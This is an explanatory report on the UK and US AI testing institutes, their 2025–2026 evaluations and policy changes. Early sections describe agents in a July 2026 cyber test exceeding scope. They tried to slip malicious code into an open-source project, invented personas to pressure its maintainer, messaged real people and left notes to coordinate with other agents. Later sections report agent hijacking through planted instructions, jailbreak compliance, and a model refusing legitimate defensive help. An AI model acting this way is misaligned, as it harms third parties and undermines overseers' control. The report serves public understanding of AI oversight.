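Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

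In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and one agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same task, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on an alert human.

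The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had already been going on for about three days. They had no dedicated monitoring of the test while it ran.

Several of the causes were the institute's own choices. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had not told them what they must not do there. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that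 judgment quickly enough as models improved.

It is harder to judge how much the incident shows about the models. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and called its evidence on this mixed. An agent that believes it is in an exercise is less alarming than one that knows it is not, though either would have done the maintainer the same damage. The models were also running in a configuration that the public cannot buy.

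OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in their own tests over the preceding weeks. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' new tools were. That suspicion is less convincing for a government body that has no model to sell and stood to be embarrassed. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, presented the episode as a success, telling The Indian Express that finding such behaviour "is exactly what AISI was set up to do". This is only partly right, because the institute was set up to find it in a controlled setting, and here one of the safeguards was a volunteer on a public software project.

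The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, was less comfortable. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not single out the institute, but he said that detecting the recent incidents after the fact would not be enough. In the NCSC's statement, he called for real-time oversight, which the institute had lacked, and clear plans for the unexpected.

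The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it restarted them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of each test, and a review of how it designs tests and the environments they run in. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reported that several of the institute's teams had made the changes with the cyber centre's support and that most testing could resume, but that more work remained. The institute had investigated itself, and in August it was still agreeing the scope of an independent review with METR.

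The pause lasted about two months, and in the middle of it OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest model for hacking. Some testing continued, and on 28 September the institute published the results of a new behaviour test. The test gave agents a chance to commit the kind of offence the institute had seen in July, this time entirely in simulation. It found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assigned scope more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

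OpenAI had described Astra in more flattering terms at launch, saying it excelled at "respecting task boundaries", according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both statements may be true, since a model can keep to its task in ordinary work and still overstep in some simulations. But a developer has an interest in publicising the good behaviour and none in publicising the overstepping, which is a good practical argument for having a government body run behaviour tests.

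### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Staff built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. Unlike in The Last Ones, they did not plant a route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the reviewers found no complete path through it.

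The models had to recover a credential belonging to the administrator of the company's research network. They received this objective but no hints. The figures below combine those in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
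|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

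The most awkward caveat is that a wrongly configured router, which the institute's checks had missed, let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold inside a company, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could get in from outside. The error weakens the comparison between models less than it weakens the headline result. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, as the comparison implies, it failed every time despite this unintended advantage.

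Help Net Security lists further limits from the institute's technical report. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work properly inside the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small and ran on the company's own machines, whereas most real organisations rely on cloud services. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off. But a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the scores, and the institute regards its results as a minimum.

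The cyber centre used the findings to advise the public within hours. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told Infosecurity Magazine's readers that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, and he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027.

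Since July, the institute had also changed how it ran its tests. It ran these with the internet off and separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the exercise, as described in CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The router error shows that the institute can still misconfigure a range, though this time the mistake could not have harmed anyone outside.

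### What the institute checks before release

Few of these results come from pre-deployment tests in the strict sense. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a profile written after the renaming, counted only two detailed model evaluations that the institute had published up to then, one of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Both were joint tests with the American center and dated from late 2024. The Claude report covered four domains.

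The institute has since published nothing as broad about a single model. Its reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were cyber evaluations, although the GPT-5.5 evaluation also assessed safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also published findings on misalignment from testing a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and a test of whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model.

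The institute still tests new models for other dangers, including biological ones. The New York Times reporter whose article ran in The Indian Express watched four of its experts use an automated attack to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The same team had recently broken the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The public learns about biological testing through general trends and unnamed examples, so it can't see which company's model did badly. The secrecy that Kyle mentioned in Munich is easier to defend here than elsewhere, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help other attackers.

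No such reason applies to persuasion or other social effects, but the institute has not published a pre-release result on them for any named model. It may have included some in its private reports to developers, who decide whether to mention them in their system cards.

The institute also tends to publish its findings late. Its scope test of GPT-6 Astra came out more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, and its Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after that model's release. The joint test of 2024 was no faster, appearing four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet. The limited time for testing is a more serious problem. Four days were enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra on the same range would have taken nearly two of them. A slow but capable model could look harmless because the testers ran out of time.

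Even four days of access depend on a company's willingness to hand over the model, and by autumn 2026 they also depended on the US government's attitude. In October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

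## The United States recasts its institute, January to July 2025

The American institute got its new name four months after the British one, under President Donald Trump. Trump revoked Biden's AI order soon after returning to office in January 2025, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. In the platform, quoted by The National (2026), the party called the order dangerous and said it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI. Republicans instead wanted AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

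The revocation ended the order's reporting duty for developers of very large models. It did not abolish the institute (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February. She had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She had also helped write Biden's order (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*), so her departure was no great surprise. Two weeks later, after press reports that the administration was targeting NIST, Meyer wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for", but this proved wrong.

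### Instructions to research partners

A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations helped the institute develop testing methods, and each member signed a research agreement with NIST. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members new instructions. According to the summary in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in what models produced.

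Smith relied on Wired for this, but NIST's own pages support part of the account. In its original call for members, NIST (2023) asked for expertise in "responsible AI" and in "socio-technical methodologies", which study a system together with the people who use it. Neither is on the list NIST was using in October 2026, which includes security vulnerabilities, workforce skills and psychometrics. The new wording also has clear political origins. "Human flourishing" was in the Republican platform, and in late January Trump had signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

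Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that fairness is a matter of measurement. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT with ten varieties of English. For varieties other than standard American or British English, the model's comprehension was 9% lower, and its answers were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. People who get poorer service because of their dialect have a legitimate complaint, regardless of politics.

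Another of her examples is more debatable. When she and other colleagues asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts, only 16% included women, although women make up 43.9% of the profession in the United States. Testers can measure that gap, but someone has to decide whether a model should mirror the workforce. Ideological bias, which NIST had asked its partners to work on, is even harder to measure objectively, because testers must first agree on what a neutral answer would be.

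Peter Kyle had justified taking bias out of the British institute's work by saying that scientists should not make political judgments, whereas the American instructions required them to make one. The instructions had little bearing on testing before release, which had not covered bias anyway. They matter more as evidence about independence, because within about two months a president's political priority had reached the outside researchers who worked with the testers. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) notes that NIST had long guarded its apolitical reputation, but that such tensions were not new there.

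### The statement of 3 June

In late May, the institute still looked likely to keep the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources for the planned name, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. Under the draft, the body would keep largely the same responsibilities.

Five days later, on 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only when giving the institute's old name. It names the center as industry's main point of contact in government and lists six other tasks. The table sorts all seven by their main purpose.

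| Task | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Act as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research | Promotion and testing |
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Promotion |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Testing |
| Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Testing and promotion |
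| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Testing |
| Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Testing |
| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and ensure American dominance of international standards | Diplomacy |

Most of the tasks on the list involve testing, and much of that was not new. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already made the center the main contact and assigned it tests for weapons and hacking, and the center was already working with most of the same agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. The tasks with no equivalent in Biden's testing orders concern foreign rivals, and they led to the center's later evaluations of Chinese models.

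Lutnick's department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already show over those they only expect. In the June statement, officials mentioned covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, whereas Biden's memorandum had not limited tests for it to foreign models. The officials also left out the memorandum's civil rights clause and its minimum number of tests.

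There is little sign that more capable models prompted the American change. Lutnick cited no test results, and his department said only that AI systems were developing rapidly. Kyle, by contrast, cited the British institute's measurements of rising capabilities when he renamed it.

### What Lutnick meant by national security

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence, he said the center would ensure that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". National security is also the stated subject of the center's main tests. Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, wrote the next day that the language was "somewhat contradictory".

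Lutnick did not say which censorship or regulations he meant. He may have meant the reporting requirement Biden had imposed, though Trump had already revoked it. He is very unlikely to have meant the institute's testing, which was voluntary.

The sentences are consistent if Lutnick objected to compulsion but not to testing. Companies could then get the government's help finding dangers without giving it a veto. But he also promised that their systems would remain secure, and the center cannot keep them secure if a company ignores its findings. He did not explain what would happen if a model did badly in testing.

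His position makes more sense if "national security" has two meanings. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, begins with a quotation from Trump calling global technological dominance a "national security imperative". On this view, a rule that slows down an American developer is bad for security. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is also bad for security, in the more familiar sense. Officials can therefore cite national security to justify both testing a model and releasing it quickly. These two aims conflict only when a test finds something serious shortly before a release.

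### The center's tasks in the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan was a set of recommendations. Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did with it.

The White House recommended that the center work with frontier developers to test their models for national security risks, including new kinds of cyber attack and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bullock, who works on AI law, singled out this section for praise because the White House recognised that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". That wording is somewhat broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks", since a novel risk may not have been demonstrated yet.

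The center also had a new, more practical task: to help the AI and cybersecurity industries include AI in the standards, procedures and equipment of incident response teams, the specialists who respond to cyber attacks. The White House also recommended that the center research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of how far they follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The law firm Steptoe noted that the center could not issue regulations, but that its evaluations might eventually lead to some.

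In July Trump also signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias, which it defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety. The administration was still interested in bias. It wanted the center to look for political bias in Chinese models, and it used purchasing rules to address bias in American ones.

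### Promoting an industry and testing it

OpenAI had asked for a body similar to the new center. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that the government reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for AI companies (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*). A week after Lutnick's statement, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt, put this function first in slides he showed the agency's advisory committee. He described the center as industry's main contact for testing and joint research, without mentioning weapons or hacking (Burkhardt, 2025, *NIST Announcements*).

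There is a reasonable case for giving one body both jobs. The center needs companies to hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and they are more likely to do so if they find the center helpful. NIST has long worked with industry on measurement and standards. A company that wants to sell a secure product can also use an honest list of the product's flaws.

If the center's staff found that an American model could help someone make a weapon, they would have to report this to a department that wants American AI to dominate the world. They could still test properly, but outsiders would have trouble knowing whether they had. The best protection would be to publish results for American models as readily as for Chinese ones, but Lutnick's department made no commitment to publish anything. Steptoe quotes a recommendation to publish, but it is about Chinese models.

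The diplomatic task makes this worse, because a center that argues against foreign regulation has to persuade other governments that American models need few controls, and an alarming result from its own tests would weaken its case. The British institute had a milder form of the problem, since its parent department planned to use Anthropic's models in public services, but Kyle did not ask the testers to oppose regulation abroad. One body can probably promote and test the same industry if its promoters have no say over the test results, but the June statement does not provide for that separation.

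### Continuity or a change of priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed Lutnick's announcement. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from domestic and foreign models. The group also noted that the administration's proposed budget maintained funding for AI research.

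The list of tasks largely supports Carson on testing, as does the early draft that Axios described. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also found the body's main role "more or less the same". The Action Plan strengthened his case in July by calling for major investment in AI interpretability (understanding why a model gives the answers it does), control and robustness, a call that Americans for Responsible Innovation praised. These subjects are closely related to loss of control, which Lutnick's department had not mentioned. Another policy group, IAPS, was also favourable about tests led by the center in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*.

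But Carson's group wanted the government to give the center more resources and authority, so it had a reason to stress continuity. It also claimed that NIST's work evaluating frontier AI began in Trump's first term, which overstates the history, since the institute dates from November 2023.

Carvão's first reaction was similar to Carson's. The day after the announcement, he wrote that the center retained some of the institute's core objectives, and he welcomed its work on standards. He worried mainly that security covers the technical and operational side of AI, whereas safety can also cover its effects on society. He ended by asking "whether security will be enough for a safe future".

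A month later, Carvão and his co-authors were much more critical. They argued that the government had shifted its priorities from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and competition. They contrasted the institute's founding principles with Lutnick's promise to free innovators from standards and with the new center's close resemblance to OpenAI's proposal.

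Carvão and colleagues also analysed the 10,068 public comments that the White House received while preparing the Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from big technology companies supported "accelerationism", their term for putting speed first. This is good evidence that the administration's priorities differed from those of the organisations that wrote in, but weaker evidence about the center, because people were commenting on AI policy in general and most of the big companies' submissions were not accelerationist either. Carvão and colleagues also wrote that the new name "codifies governing intent", but a press statement has no legal force. In June, Carvão himself had asked Congress to write the center's mission into law and fund it permanently.

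Carson was mostly right about what the center would test American models for, and Carvão was mostly right about whom it was meant to serve. Biden had already ordered the tests for hacking and weapons, so the change of government explains them much less well than it explains the new tasks abroad, the hostility to regulation and the redefinition of bias. Carvão's worry about long-term risk is harder to settle, because the White House showed more interest in that risk in July than Lutnick had in June.

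### The consortium loses "Safety" too

The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, opened it to new members and said it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. It also wanted to promote the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan.

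NIST's stated purpose shifted away from safety. In its original notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the agency wanted measurements that would "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". By May 2026 this had become "promote the development and use of AI". In October the agency wrote of promoting "the development of super intelligence", after Trump ordered the executive branch to use that term, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.

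NIST divided the work among six task groups:

- Testing standards: preliminary drafts that private standards bodies can develop further.
- Risk annotation: tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- Evaluation methods: gaps and open questions in the science of testing.
- Bias and other limitations of generative AI.
- Documentation: templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
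- Chemical and biological security: methods of measurement and testing.

The bias group's full name is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Misleading an analyst is a different problem from serving some members of the public worse than others. NIST's description does not mention discrimination, so the group's name is weak evidence that the earlier work on fairness continued.

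The chemical and biological group is better evidence of continuity, because NIST said it was "restarting" the group from the old consortium, though this also implies that the work had stopped. At the end of 2024, NIST had described work on chemical and biological misuse and on safeguards, and expected to accept new members in 2025. Applications opened only in May 2026, and NIST did not expect activity to resume "in earnest" until August. None of the six groups has safeguards as its main subject, although the bias group's work on vulnerability to attack may partly overlap with it.

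The public may not learn much about what the groups do. FedScoop found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That finding is a little harsh given the work described in 2024, when NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Under the amended agreement of 2026, members may describe their participation only in a paragraph that NIST wrote, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. They must also send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance before publishing them.

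## The American center's evaluations of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the American center published five evaluations of Chinese AI models, the last jointly with the British institute. Lutnick and the White House had given it the task of studying foreign models, among others, in 2025. The reports are the clearest public record of what the center measures when its work is framed around security.

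The Chinese developers had released these models as open-weight, or were about to, meaning that anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own computers. Once the weights are out, the center can test a model for as long as it likes without the company's permission, which makes it more independent than when it tests unreleased American models. Each model was already in use when the center published its results, so these were not pre-deployment tests.

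### DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The center used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others privately with universities and other agencies. The full report is 69 pages long (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*).

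The center found that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In December it published scores for most of the same models next to those of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. These are some of the results, as the percentage of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
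| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek was clearly behind in hacking. In the other areas, the American lead came mostly from GPT-5. DeepSeek's V3.1 did better than Opus 4 in mathematics and slightly better in science. It also beat gpt-oss, the most similar American model in that it is free to download, on everything in the table except hacking. Lutnick said in the press release that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which fits the hacking scores much better than the other results.

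The center compared what models cost to reach a similar level of performance, which depends on how much text they generate as well as on the price per token. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini. According to the security news site iHLS, the center matched the two by performance, not by size. The press release said that "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but a comparison with one American model doesn't support the plural.

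The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, and an AI agent that reads them follows them instead of doing what its user asked. The center ran agents in a simulated environment using AgentDojo, a public testing framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to obey the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on login details.

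The absolute rates are more useful than the ratio of 12, which could describe two small risks or a small one and a large one. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) puts the rate for stealing two-factor login codes at 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts. These failure rates are too high for an agent that reads email unsupervised.

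The center used a common jailbreak to put openly malicious requests to the models. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American models to 8%. But American models had also been easy to jailbreak not long before. In the joint test of 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with about 78% of harmful requests on a single try. The two tests used different attacks and requests, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but DeepSeek's weakness looks more like that of an American model from a year earlier than something peculiar to Chinese models.

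The political-narrative test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, which the models answered in their own words in English and Chinese. The center counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated such claims four times as often as the American models.

Finally, the center measured adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

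### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The report on Kimi K2 Thinking was much shorter and came out on 12 December 2025, five weeks after the model. CAISI tested hacking, software, science, mathematics and political narratives, and counted downloads, but reported nothing on cost, hijacking or jailbreaks. It called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits the results on Cybench, where the two models tied, better than those on CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored 14 percentage points higher.

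The center improved the political test by adding questions and two languages, Spanish and Arabic, and by reporting percentages. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American user would therefore see much less of the problem than a Chinese-speaking one. The center called this score a measure of censorship, which is a little loose, because it counts agreement with official claims. A model that refused to discuss a subject would presumably score low. Readers can't compare these percentages directly with the September results because the set of questions is larger.

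On 1 May 2026 the center published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation also dropped the political test, and it still did not cover hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI (2026) concentrated on how far China was behind the United States, and estimated the gap at about eight months.

It got this figure with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

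pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The center fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, gave five subject areas equal weight, and put the abilities on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 about 14 times. The center estimated the lag by finding when American models had reached V4's level, which was around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

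The method treats ability as a single quantity, which hides V4's very uneven performance. V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on one science benchmark and all three mathematics benchmarks. It scored much lower on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), translating software between programming languages (44% against 60%) and hacking challenges (32% against 46%). The center estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks.

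DeepSeek reported that V4 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The center attributed the difference between its results and DeepSeek's to the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek had chosen which ones to report, while the center had fixed its list before seeing any results and included two private sets of tasks. Private tasks protect against a developer training a model on the test material, deliberately or by accident.

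This time the cost comparison mostly favored the Chinese model, V4. The center looked for an American model with similar performance and token prices and found only GPT-5.4 mini. It compared the two models' costs on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both solved. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

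Two more reports followed in July 2026, after Trump's June order on frontier models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the center brought back the tests of hijacking and harmful requests, and added one on biology. The political test did not return. (The center dated the report 8 July but cited Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it either revised the text or got a date wrong.)

The center judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the same hacking benchmark as before, it solved 39% of the challenges, compared with 32% for V4.

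GLM-5.2 also did surprisingly well against hijacking. The center planted instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each case, and none worked. It then used an automated system that kept refining an attack. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Chinese models are therefore not all as easy to hijack as those in the DeepSeek report, and the difference seems to depend on the developer.

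GLM-5.2's safeguards were patchy. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The center scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the scores don't show whether the answers were useful. It also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so even good scores offer limited reassurance.

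The fifth evaluation was of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July and whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, which gave people a few days to prepare for the open release. It covered only hacking. On a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41.

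The testers also used The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best two American models had finished it six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. One success in ten is still worrying in a model that anyone can run as often as they like, although the network had no defenders.

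The July reports give slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 on the exploit benchmark, 21.4% in the center's own report and 24% in the joint assessment. Both are well below Kimi K3's 32%, so the ranking does not change, but the results evidently vary somewhat with the set-up.

### User safety and national competition

The center changed its tests from report to report:

| Subject | DeepSeek, Sept 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Dec 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
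|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hacking ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harmful requests | Yes | No | No | Yes | Hacking only |
| Political narratives | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Downloads | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Hijacking bears most directly on users' own safety, because they are the ones who lose their passwords. American and Chinese companies would both want to know the results. The center included hijacking tests in two of five reports.

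A model that complies with harmful requests mostly endangers people other than its user, such as the target of a phishing campaign, but its compliance also matters to a business that builds a public chatbot on it. Refusing is not always safer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face found that an American model had too many guardrails to help with its defence, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A test that counts only refusals of malicious requests would not detect refusals of legitimate ones like these.

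Officials can use the lag in months and the download counts to compare the two countries' competitive positions, but users can learn almost nothing about risk from them. Cost matters to buyers but is not a safety measure. Hacking ability is relevant to both competition and safety, since a capable model that anyone can download is a danger to the public whichever country it comes from.

The political test is the hardest to classify. It does concern users, since a student who asks about Chinese history could get a misleading answer. But the center looked only for one government's misleading claims, so the test measures foreign influence more than accuracy.

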